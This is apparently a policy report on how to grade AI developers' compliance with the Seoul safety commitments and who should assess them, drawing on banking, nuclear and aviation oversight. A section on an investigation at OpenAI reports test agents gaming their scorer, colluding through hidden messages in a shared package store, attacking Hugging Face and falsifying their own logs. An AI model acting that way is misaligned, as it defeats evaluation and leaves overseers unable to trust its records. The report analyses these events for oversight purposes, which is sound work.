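| Written process | To set out an explicit process for a model that reaches a risk threshold | The published framework |
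| Risk condition | To continue development and deployment only if it judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold | The framework's wording on who decides and on what basis |
| Stopping rule | Not to develop or deploy the model at all if safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold | The framework's wording, including any exceptions |
| Assessment | To carry out that judgement for each model before going ahead | Dated test reports that identify the exact version of the model |
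| Restraint | To hold back any model that fails | Records of release decisions and of use inside the company |

An outsider can use public documents to check the written process, the risk condition and the stopping rule. A reviewer usually needs evidence from inside the company to check the assessment and restraint.

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compared the 12 published frameworks and found conditions for halting deployment in nine and for halting development in eight. Only six had both: those of Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Paragraph IV covers both development and deployment, so half of the published frameworks lacked at least one of the halting conditions they needed.

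METR's count records only whether a company has conditions for halting deployment, and those conditions can be too weak to matter. The count includes xAI. About half a year later, experts grading xAI for the Future of Life Institute found no procedure connecting a breached threshold to a release decision, and called its thresholds "effectively non-binding". xAI's framework relies on numerical benchmarks more than most, which makes its thresholds easier to check, but this is of little use if xAI doesn't have to act when a model crosses one.

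A reviewer also has to decide what the words of a commitment cover before looking at any company. Paragraph IV does not define "deploy", for example, and companies often use a model internally for weeks before releasing it. OpenAI disclosed in the Institute's survey that outside testing of its model finished only after a period of broad internal use. If internal use counts as deployment, OpenAI deployed the model before it had all the results, but otherwise it may have followed the paragraph exactly.

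### Which version counts

A Basel assessment team grades the rules in force on a single cut-off date. This works because countries usually amend their rules during an assessment to bring them closer to the standard. But an AI company can also weaken its framework. If it released a model in breach of its policy in March and rewrote the policy in April to allow the release, a reviewer who read only the latest version would miss the breach.

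The reviewer therefore needs to judge each decision against the version in force on the day the company made it, and use the cut-off date only for grading the framework itself. This takes some care with Anthropic, because METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of its framework since September 2023, five of them from February to July 2026. A review of the year to 8 July 2026 would have had to cover six. Anthropic makes this easier by keeping the old versions online and marking the changes in each new one.

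Anthropic also tracks changes to a separate list of safety goals in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. One goal, from February 2026, is unusually easy to check. By 1 January 2027, Anthropic was to build an internal method for getting round its safeguards against chemical and biological weapons, and the method had to do at least as well as all the participants in its public bounty programme combined. The evidence would be a report comparing the two sets of findings. Anthropic announced in October that it had succeeded. It judged its own success, but an outsider with the report could check the claim, which no one could do with a promise to advance privacy.

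### Promises that companies have rewritten

Companies have changed the stopping rule more significantly than any other part of their safety frameworks. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* of May 2025 allowed the company to deploy or store a model only if the model's capabilities were far enough below the next threshold, or if Anthropic had put stricter safeguards in place and assessed the model again. Anthropic replaced this policy with version 3.0 in February 2026. The experts on the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that the company had turned a commitment to pause unilaterally into a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

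Anthropic (2026) explained that it had learned a great deal about the policy's benefits and shortcomings in more than two years and wanted to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), gives this explanation some support. It has a whole section on risk reports and their external review, along with an appendix on commitments related to competitors. Anthropic appears to have strengthened its promises about disclosure and weakened its promise to stop, and a single grade for the whole document would hide this difference.

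Other companies have also loosened their commitments. The Institute's experts found that OpenAI left itself room to adjust its requirements in response to competitors, that Google DeepMind had effectively voided its earlier commitments to pause, and that Meta had retreated from its own pause commitment. Meta had written that it would stop developing a model that reached its critical threshold if it could not reduce the risk. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) concluded that the voluntary system had begun to erode before governments had established a durable alternative.

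Companies have also dropped promises about how customers may use their models. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all reversed earlier bans on military uses, according to the Institute. The Seoul text included none of these bans, so a reviewer of paragraph IV would leave them out, but the reversals are relevant to how long companies keep their promises.

The companies defend a conditional pause by arguing that stopping alone may achieve little if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model a month later. Google made this argument in its framework as early as February 2025, writing that adopting its protocols might depend on whether others adopted similar ones. The argument is strongest for misuse, because a criminal can switch to the other model. It is weaker for the danger that a company loses control of its own model, because a pause does reduce that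 danger. A conditional pause also leaves every company free to continue if each waits for the others to stop.

On a plain reading, a weaker stopping rule breaks the Seoul promise, because paragraph IV has no exception for competitors. But the Seoul text also says that companies' approaches, "as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII", may evolve if they publish their reasons, and Anthropic could argue that this clause covers paragraph IV. Basel assessors could refer such a question to the Committee, but nobody has that role for the Seoul text. A reviewer would therefore have to choose a reading, publish it in advance and apply it to every company.

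A company may also act more cautiously than its policy requires. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). That month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that keeping control of AI depends partly on whether developers are willing, or required, to hold a model back (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). The pause is evidence that Anthropic is willing, but a pause in general release need not stop development, and the company can end it at any time. A reviewer should credit the pause under restraint and leave the grade for the stopping rule unchanged, in line with Basel's rule against offsetting.

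### Is a safety framework binding?

The Basel Committee has seven tests of whether a country's rules are binding, and a reviewer can adapt them to companies. The table applies them to version 3.4 of Anthropic's framework, which took effect on 8 July 2026 and was still current in early December.

| Basel test | Anthropic's framework | Result |
|---|---|---|
| It belongs to a clear hierarchy of laws and rules | Anthropic calls it voluntary and has a separate compliance framework for California and EU law | Not met |
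| It is public and easy to find | Anthropic publishes every version on one page | Met |
| Those it covers, and their supervisors, see it as binding | Anthropic has a policy for staff to report non-compliance without retaliation, but no supervisor enforces the framework | Partly met |
| A court would probably uphold it | No court has ruled on such a framework | Doubtful |
| Breaking it has the same practical effect as breaking a law | The most likely consequences are internal action and bad publicity | Not met |
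| Its language is clear and matches the standard in substance and spirit | Outside experts criticise its qualitative thresholds and its conditional pause | Partly met |
| Its substance should stay in force for the foreseeable future | Anthropic changed the stopping rule in February 2026 and issued four more versions by July | Not met |

The results on law could change. Under California's SB 53, a court could enforce at least one of Anthropic's two documents. A reviewer would need to check which promises appear in the legally required framework and which appear only in the voluntary one. If the stopping rule is only in the voluntary framework, a company could drop it without changing anything California can enforce.

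The framework's main weakness is that Anthropic can change it so easily. Frequent revision is not in itself a failure, because the Basel test concerns a document's substance and some of the new versions may contain only small corrections. Anthropic says it keeps refining the policy because the field is evolving so fast, which is reasonable when the science is young. But a bank regulator normally has to consult the public or persuade a legislature before weakening a rule, whereas Anthropic can publish a new version the same day. More changes are likely. The company plans a further policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026).

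A country whose bank rules did this badly on the seven tests would get little credit for them. Treating a voluntary framework the same way would be harsh, since the Seoul signatories did not promise to make a law. The tests are more useful for showing readers how far they can rely on a promise. If a company can rewrite a document at any time, a "compliant" grade for it should include the document's date and version number.

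### The company's own words or a common standard

A reviewer can judge a company by its own framework or by a standard that applies to every company. Suppose one company promises not to release a model that raises novices' success at a dangerous laboratory task by more than 20%. It measures a 22% increase and releases the model anyway. A competitor promises only to "carefully consider" such results, measures a 40% increase and releases its model too. A reviewer who judged each company by its own framework would fail the first and pass the second, although the second company's model is probably more dangerous, and companies would soon learn to promise less.

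A common standard avoids this. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the 12 published frameworks against the same 65 weighted criteria. They work for SaferAI, an AI risk management non-profit, and the Future of Life Institute based its framework indicators on SaferAI's. Under criteria like these, a vague promise rightly gets a low mark.

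But the companies did not agree to those criteria. Microsoft argues in its framework that qualitative thresholds are more flexible while understanding of risk assessment is still developing. It could fairly object if a grader deducted marks for not giving numbers. Wang and colleagues raised a similar problem with the White House commitments, which made the same demands of companies that train frontier models and companies that mostly use models built by others.

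The best solution is probably to give two grades and never average them. One would show how well the company's framework matches the Seoul text, with any extra criteria marked as the reviewer's own. The other would show whether the company followed its framework. In the example, the careful company would do well on the first grade and badly on the second, and its vague competitor would do the reverse. Readers could then see that the two companies have different problems.

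### A worked grade

A reviewer has to define materiality before grading the five parts of paragraph IV. The closest equivalent to a change in a bank's reported ratios is whether a deviation could have led the company to proceed with a model it should have held back. The scale below is invented, but its four grades follow Basel's.

| Score | Grade | Meaning for paragraph IV |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Compliant | No deviation that could affect a decision to go ahead |
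| 2 | Largely compliant | A small chance of affecting a decision, such as an assessment with a minor test missing |
| 1 | Partially non-compliant | A real chance of affecting a decision, such as tests on an older version of the model |
| 0 | Non-compliant | The required rule is missing, or the company went ahead without an assessment or against its result |

Take an invented company with an excellent framework. It has a written process, a risk condition and a stopping rule without exceptions, and it assessed every model on time. One model exceeded the threshold, and the company released it anyway. Its scores are 3, 3, 3, 3 and 0:

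- The average is 12 ÷ 15 = 80%, which most readers would take for a good result.
- Under Basel's one-notch guidance, the zero means that the company can get no better than partially non-compliant overall.

The average is misleading here because the first four parts exist mainly to make the fifth happen. A second invented company that scores 2 on everything averages only 67%, but it could be largely compliant overall. The average ranks the company that released a dangerous model above this one, which has several small faults, and the cap reverses the order.

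The cap can also produce misleading grades. If a reviewer defines the components badly, a company could get a zero for something trivial, such as putting its process in the wrong document, and the cap would lower its whole grade. Having too many components would lower every company's grade. On the 30 yes-or-no indicators for the White House commitments, even OpenAI had five zeros. If each indicator counted as a component, none of the 16 companies could do better than partially non-compliant, and the grade would no longer distinguish good companies from bad ones. The cap works best with a few components that all matter. Even then, a reviewer should be free to depart from it and explain why, as Basel assessors are.

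A reviewer who applies the cap to a scale with more than four grades also has to decide in advance how large one notch is. Anthropic's lowest domain grade in the AI Safety Index was a D+, for existential safety. One step up on the Institute's scale is a C-, but one full letter up is a C+, the overall grade Anthropic received.

If the reviewer could not find out whether the first company had held back any models, the company's score could be anything from 80% to 100%, and its grade anything from partially non-compliant to compliant. Publishing this range would be more honest than choosing a zero or a 3, and would give the company a reason to provide the records. If no model had reached a threshold, restraint would not apply, and the reviewer would grade only the other four parts.

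### No capital ratio for AI

Korea's lighter treatment of unconfirmed letters of credit raises a bank's leverage ratio by an amount that anyone with the figures can calculate, but there is no comparable figure for an AI developer's weak stopping rule. In Basel's terms, nearly every deviation by an AI developer is non-quantifiable, so the grade depends on expert judgement.

The thresholds themselves are not comparable. The wording that METR collected on biological weapons shows how far apart they are:

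- Anthropic has a threshold for models that can "significantly help" people with basic technical training to make and use such weapons.
- OpenAI's "high" threshold is meaningful help for a novice, compared with the tools available in 2021.
- Google DeepMind considers how much additional harm to expect, compared with a world without generative AI.
- Microsoft distinguishes four levels, depending on how skilled the user is and whether the threat is already known.

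A test showing that novices complete twice as many steps with a model's help would not settle whether the help is "significant" or "meaningful". Controlled trials comparing people working with and without the model would give the most direct evidence, but the Future of Life Institute found that no company had run one for the flagship models it graded.

A reviewer could give every developer's model the same tests, much as banks measured the risk of identical portfolios in the Basel Committee's 2013 studies. The results would show which models are more capable and whether some companies' own tests miss things that others find, but not how much risk is too much. The Basel Committee's members settled that question for leverage by agreeing on 3%, which was a negotiated judgement as much as a scientific result. Developers and governments have not agreed on a number for AI. Until they do, reviewers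 can publish their reasoning and have a second team check it against earlier grades, as Basel does.

### Several models in one review

A Basel assessment takes about a year, and its cut-off date comes almost three months before publication. Suppose a developer releases models in February, May, August and November, and a review with an October cut-off is published in January. The review would cover at most three of the four models and would miss the November model, which most customers would be using.

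The AI Safety Index has this problem too, even though it was published only about a month after its evidence cutoff. For its indicator on how companies specify their models' behaviour, the Institute examined Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the introduction already discussed newer models from both companies, Fable 5 and Sol.

A narrower review can be much quicker. The assessment window for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) was one month. METR examined only the risks from AI agents that developers use internally, at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It could not have used that month to examine everything the companies promised at Seoul.

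For paragraph IV, a reviewer could split the work by how fast each part changes. The written process, risk condition and stopping rule need a full review once a year and a short one whenever the company publishes a new version. The reviewer needs to check the assessment and restraint at every major release, and record the model's exact version and the framework in force that day. Basel assessors also consider whether a deviation could become serious within three years, which is too long for companies that release several models a year. Twelve months would be more realistic, though the reviewer would still have to judge how the company's rules would work for models that do not exist yet.

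## Choosing the assessor and giving it access

To find out whether a company held back a dangerous model, a reviewer has to read records that only the company has. The reviewer gets access only if the company agrees or a law requires it. Four kinds of assessor could review the records, and each has serious weaknesses.

| | Rival companies | Private evaluators | National authority | International body |
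|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expertise | Very high | High, but few people | Uneven, because companies pay more | Mostly on loan from members |
| Independence | Weak, since reviewers compete with the company and will face review themselves | Depends on who pays and who can end the access | Good towards the company, weaker towards the government | Good towards any one company, but members bargain |
| Access | Whatever the rival allows | By contract | By law | Through the host country |
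| Funding | The companies | Donations or fees | Taxes or levies | Member governments |
| Secrecy | Poor, because a competitor learns the secrets | Contracts and the evaluator's own security | Legal duties and penalties | Every extra country adds a risk |
| Power to publish | By mutual consent | By contract, with redactions | Set by law | Members usually approve the text |

### Nuclear operators review one another

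Basel's assessors are peers, so the closest equivalent for AI would be developers reviewing each other. American nuclear operators have reviewed each other for more than four decades. The 1979 Three Mile Island accident convinced them that one badly run plant could end the whole industry, and within months they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). Every US utility with a working nuclear plant belongs to it.

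Roughly every two years, a team of INPO staff and experienced people from other utilities spends about two weeks at a plant. They watch the operators work, interview staff and compare what they find with INPO's own objectives, which go beyond the legal minimum. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (best) to 5. The public doesn't see the grade, but chief executives learn one another's grades at a yearly meeting, according to the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, which examined INPO in 2011 as a model for offshore drilling.

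A poor grade also costs a utility money, because the utilities insure their plants through Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and considers the grade when it sets premiums. The utilities own the insurer together, so the reviewers' employers have a reason to be strict: they would share the cost of an accident at a plant graded too leniently.

INPO has still needed a regulator with legal power behind it. In his 1994 book *Hostages of Each Other*, the political scientist Joseph Rees describes how INPO spent years criticising the management of Peach Bottom, a plant in Pennsylvania, with little result. In 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission learned that operators were sleeping on duty there and ordered the plant to shut. INPO's president then sent the utility a scathing letter, which helped push out the utility's two top executives soon afterwards.

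Two sets of inspectors can also miss the same problem. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid. Neither INPO's teams nor the Commission's resident inspectors had caught it.

The utilities that founded INPO mostly sold power in separate territories, so they lost little by teaching each other. Oil companies do compete, and the Deepwater commission expected them to be warier about sharing what they know. AI developers are in a similar or worse position. They also have no mutual insurer, and although they could found one, nobody has the loss records to price a policy against a runaway model, and the worst losses could exceed what the members could pay.

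### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their internal safety tests on the other's released models, and OpenAI (2025) published its findings that August. Neither company seems to have used the exercise to embarrass the other. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model. Anthropic also gave a good reason to repeat the exercise: designing test scenarios involves so many choices that no single team can explore all the useful ones.

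The exercise was a limited model for reviewing commitments, though. The two companies tested finished products, which any well-funded outsider could also have done, and did not examine each other's training records, unreleased models or release decisions. The cooperation was also fragile. The same summer, Anthropic cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for allegedly breaking its terms of service, although it said it would keep access open for safety tests.

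### Why competitors make awkward reviewers

A reviewer checking paragraph IV of the Seoul commitments would want to know how a model was trained, what it can do and when the company plans to release it. The same information would be very valuable to a competitor. INPO's visitors could take a better maintenance routine back to their own plants, to everyone's benefit, but an engineer who has seen a rival's training method will still know it after returning to work.

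Competition law adds a second problem. US and EU law forbid competitors from agreeing to limit output, and regulators are suspicious when competitors exchange plans that would make such an agreement easier. If the leading developers promised not to release any model until the others had approved it, the arrangement could look like a cartel even if their motive was safety. They could lower the risk by giving the records to an independent secretariat, which would tell them only its conclusions. They could also ask the US Department of Justice for a business review letter, in which the department says in advance whether it intends to challenge a plan.

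Rivals can also be unfairly harsh. In the 1970s an executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device sat on a committee responsible for the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' boiler code. He helped bring about an official letter that made a new competitor's device look unsafe, and the competitor lost sales. In 1982 the Supreme Court held the society liable under antitrust law.

Leniency is probably the greater danger. The Basel Committee can draw assessors from about 20 jurisdictions, so two of them need not grade each other in quick succession. If five developers reviewed each other, every company would soon face reviewers it had recently graded. Each could then benefit from overlooking the others' faults if they did the same. Developers can still supply tests and temporary experts, but somebody else should decide the grade.

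### Six days inside OpenAI

Private evaluators have had much more access since the summer of 2026. The clearest example of what they can do with it is the investigation of the July attack on Hugging Face. Two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety non-profit, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. METR published its report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on 26 August.

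OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which AI agents try to break into software through known flaws. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart. But some tasks were impossible by mistake, and agents looking for a way to cheat discovered that they could leave each other messages in a shared store of software packages. About 1,200 agents posted more than 70,000 messages and files there.

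METR could explain why the agents attacked Hugging Face because OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning. Within hours, agents had worked out how to generate the answer to any task, but they did not use this method because they wrongly believed that the scoring program would read their transcripts and disqualify them. So they organised research into fooling the scorer, with one agent directing much of the work. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the scoring worked. An outsider who saw only the attack would probably have guessed that they wanted to steal the answers.

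Some agents also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, some recorded commands were not the ones the agent had run. The falsification was small in scale, but any assessor who relies on a company's logs now has to check whether the company's AI has altered them.

OpenAI had planned a two-day visit. It invited the investigators back twice, the second time because they had complained that their data were incomplete. The extra access let them correct at least one significant mistake. They had taken a recurring name on the message board for a phase of a project, and learned on their last visit that it belonged to an agent coordinating many of the others. A reviewer who gets one short visit and a fixed set of files may never discover an error like this.

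The investigation covered only a few days in July and left out earlier incidents during training, a later intrusion into OpenAI's own systems, and the company's plans to fix the problem. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to give much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. OpenAI could redact any non-public information and allowed only 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, although the private version had over 100.

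METR also admitted that it depends on good relations with companies and did not want to discourage them from inviting investigators. These concerns influenced judgement calls during drafting and redaction, although the team stood by its conclusions.

Longer access has also helped outsiders test safeguards. METR's *Updates* page describes two exercises, at Anthropic in March and at OpenAI in October, in which one or two people spent three weeks attacking the systems that monitor the company's own AI agents. Both exercises revealed new vulnerabilities. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders who test only the finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier. Much of the risk also depends on company procedures, such as whether the monitors cover every place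 a model runs.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026 Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". The evaluators would verify that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised much the same on 12 September. The agreements that followed differ greatly.

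Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had started work. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reported that six people had company laptops, office space and about the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk staff. Anthropic gave up any veto over what METR publishes, but it can still require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

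The terms have changed a lot from earlier ones. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) discloses that Anthropic had the right to block that review completely, and that the three METR researchers had seen only the company's internal risk report. Anthropic made no redactions, but readers had no guarantee of that when the work began. Anthropic's other evaluators still get less access and weaker publication rights than METR.

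On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as assessors. OpenAI can ask them to redact confidential information and delay publication. The table compares the terms for two of them with METR's terms at Anthropic.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| People and time | Six people, under a pledge of ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks from early December |
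| Scope | Risks, incidents and safety practices | Whether models try to subvert human control, and whether OpenAI would notice | How good OpenAI's own alignment tests are |
| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's risk staff | Selected models, training data and records | A handful of models, selected tests and many transcripts |
| Redactions | Narrow categories set in advance | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
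| Matter it cannot publish | Only what falls under a redaction | What employees say, unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Right to explain limits | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says the right to explain its limits publicly is an essential part of the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to list what it asked to see and what OpenAI refused. This rule takes little effort and is useful, because a company that rejects a reasonable request must expect readers to hear about it. Transluce can also take a dispute to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report.

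The ban on publishing results about internal models is a much bigger restriction than it sounds, because at least one of the models in the July attack was internal. Under Transluce's terms, an assessor could have found out what that model did but would have been allowed to tell only OpenAI and its board committee.

At OpenAI, METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. It also expects to test the company's monitoring again. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thought this looked much like contract work. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*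 (2026) also found the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had described, and Transluce itself says its access is not comparable.

None of OpenAI's four assessors has the job of checking whether the company followed its safety framework when it decided to release a model. Their alignment research may be excellent and still leave the "restraint" part of paragraph IV ungraded. Amodei's pledge does include adherence to commitments, so METR could choose to grade that part at Anthropic.

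### When the evidence is confidential

METR's first large report from inside Anthropic shows how much a company can withhold even without a veto. METR studied how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR assigned the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff for eleven weeks. They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on computing power and staffing. They concluded that models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, though 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

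METR could publish that conclusion, but Anthropic redacted the majority of the evidence METR found most informative, according to the opening note of METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could accelerate other developers. It could redact anything non-public from this report, a broader right than the one it announced in October, which covers only narrow categories. The difference may be because METR began the work in August, before that announcement.

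On 27 November Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons business committee, wrote to Anthropic about the redactions. White, the company's head for the UK and Ireland, refused a week later to supply the full report or the missing information (White 2026). White accepted that this makes it "hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

Anthropic's reason is plausible, since detailed instructions for speeding up AI research would help its competitors and could make the AI race more dangerous. But without the full evidence, readers have to trust METR's judgement, and other evaluators cannot check it. A second assessor with the same access could read the full evidence and report whether it agrees, much as a Basel Review Team reads a draft. Anthropic would give up little secrecy, because only a few more people would see the evidence, under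 the same rules.

An assessor also has to keep the secrets it learns. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality and limits details of unreleased models to the researchers directly involved, who discuss them only by codename. Even so, it reported that attackers stole a key for using public models in March and searched its systems for weaknesses in May, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive. If one evaluator works inside several leading developers, a thief may find it easier to attack the evaluator than any of the companies.

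### Who pays the evaluator

METR takes no payment from the companies for its assessments and says donations fund it. It raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026. It does accept free use of models, worth roughly $400,000 in the Hugging Face investigation. Transluce is also working unpaid at OpenAI.

Anthropic pays the consultancy Accenture to embed evaluators, but said when it announced the arrangement that pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Evidence from another industry supports this view. In a trial across 473 factories in Gujarat, India, the economist Esther Duflo and colleagues changed how environmental auditors got their work. Under the normal system, each factory chose and paid its auditor, and auditors routinely reported pollution just below the legal limit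 when it was above the limit.

The researchers instead assigned auditors to half the factories at random, paid them from a central fund and had other people repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was above it, and their factories cut pollution. The trial changed several things at once, so it does not isolate the effect of payment. Still, a levy on AI developers that paid for assessors they could not choose would copy most of the trial's design.

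An assessor's independence depends on more than money. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that accounting rules would require auditors with such ties to withdraw, that METR has too few staff, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it grants.

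The objection about authority is the hardest to answer, since a public pledge makes it embarrassing for Anthropic to end the access but not impossible. On independence, METR's record is better than Gyges suggests. It disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of its best evidence, though the company must have disliked the disclosure. After reviewing part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR (2026) released both its original review and a later one that anticipated changes to the report, and explained how they differed, so readers could see what the discussions with the company had changed.

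### The Global Network Initiative's assessments

Technology companies have accepted outside assessment of voluntary promises before. Google, Microsoft and Yahoo helped found the Global Network Initiative (GNI) in 2008 with human rights groups, investors and academics. Members promise to protect users' privacy and freedom of expression when governments demand data or censorship. Every two or three years, an assessor examines how well each company has kept its promises.

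The company chooses a GNI-accredited assessor and pays for the assessment. The assessor interviews staff and examines a selection of real cases, such as a government's request for a user's emails. It then sends a confidential report to GNI's board, which includes representatives of companies and the other groups. The board decides whether the company is making "good-faith efforts" to implement the principles "with improvement over time". It found that every company met this standard in the first three rounds.

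GNI has shown that competitors will let outsiders see sensitive cases, and AI reviewers could copy its case studies by tracing a few release decisions from the first test to the launch. But GNI's test of good faith is easy to pass, and the public learns little about which companies did better. Companies could also withhold trade secrets, privileged legal advice and anything a government had ordered them to keep secret. In 2013, after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of US surveillance, the Electronic Frontier Foundation left GNI because the companies could not speak freely about what the government required of them. An AI assessor will have the same problem if a developer does classified work.

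### An audit needs something to audit against

Several people now want to turn these experiments into a profession. In January 2026 Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, and colleagues proposed in *Frontier AI Auditing* that auditors examine a whole company's safety and security practices. They described four levels of assurance, so that a reader who knew the level would not mistake a six-week pilot for a full audit. At the lowest level, an auditor has limited time and access, as in most outside testing so far, while at the highest, governments could rely on the results to verify a treaty.

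Evaluators are also writing their own rules. Transluce will document its conditions at OpenAI using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard on minimum operating conditions. If others do the same, readers could compare assessors' access across companies.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) fears that people talk about auditing AI companies as if the science were further along than it is. Cotra took part in METR's investigation at OpenAI but wrote this in a personal capacity. Accountants check structured figures against settled rules, but AI companies do not make standardised claims about risk, and nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model would try to escape control. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) cites Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, as saying that expertise and repeatable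 tests matter as well as access.

Cotra's argument is a strong objection to certifying a model as safe, but a weaker one to reviewing whether a company kept its promises. An assessor can establish whether the company ran the tests it promised, on the right version and before release, without knowing how well those tests measure the danger. The two findings need separate labels, or readers will take "kept its promises" to mean "safe".

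### A national authority

The obvious advantage of a national authority is that it can assess a company without being invited. It can demand records, punish a company that refuses, and return the following year even if its last report was damning. It can also impose secrecy by law and prosecute its own staff for leaks.

An authority may need fewer staff than people expect. METR's study at Anthropic took about 2.5 × 11 = 27.5 person-weeks. Four studies of that size a year at each of five developers would take 20 × 27.5 = 550 person-weeks, or 12 to 13 people working 44 weeks a year. That is about a third of the EU AI Office's model evaluation unit. Hiring these people is difficult because AI companies also want them and can pay several times a civil service salary. The authority could instead use its legal powers to appoint METR or a similar group, whose experts would keep their employer but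 no longer depend on the developers' goodwill.

A regulator can also end up serving the industry it regulates, which is known as capture. One US agency both collected revenue from offshore drilling and policed its safety, until the government broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon disaster. Governments have a similar conflict over AI, since they buy AI models, hope for economic growth from them and want to stay ahead of foreign rivals. The body that assesses companies should at least be separate from the one that promotes or buys their products.

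National interest can bias a government's assessment for or against a company. A government may go easy on a company it considers important for its military lead, or use a safety finding to punish one it has quarrelled with.

### An international body

An international assessor would apply one standard to every company, wherever it is based, and would have less reason to protect any of them. But it would have difficulty gaining access to the companies. The International Atomic Energy Agency is the closest thing to an international inspectorate. Its inspectors can visit nuclear sites because countries have signed agreements that let them in, and a country can still object to a particular inspector.

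AI would be harder to inspect in this way. The nuclear inspectors mostly account for material that nobody can copy, but a thief can copy a model's weights, and an inspector can memorise a training method. The United States is unlikely to let a team with Chinese members study unreleased American models, and China would presumably refuse a team with American members. Both countries might accept a team with no members from either, but it would lack many of the people who know these systems best.

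### Reviewing the authorities instead

In a two-level design, national authorities would assess the developers and an international body would review the authorities, so foreign inspectors would not have to enter companies. The international body would check whether each authority has the power to see internal records, has enough qualified staff, is free from political instructions, and acts on what it finds.

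The international reviewers should look at real cases as well as laws. Otherwise they would repeat the weakness of a Basel assessment, which can give the top grade to a country whose banks break the rules. They could read a random sample of the authority's company assessments, on its premises and with the technical secrets removed. Suppose an authority completed 20 assessments in a year and three were seriously deficient:

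- A sample of four files would include at least one bad file about 51% of the time.
- A sample of eight would do so about 81% of the time.

The reviewers therefore need a fairly large sample, and they, not the authority, must draw it.

Aviation has worked in roughly this way for decades. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, each country certifies its own airlines, and other countries generally accept the certificates. Because some countries issued certificates without proper inspections, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, began mandatory audits of national authorities in 1999. Its auditors check that a country has suitable laws, trained inspectors and a way to get safety problems fixed, but they do not grade the airlines.

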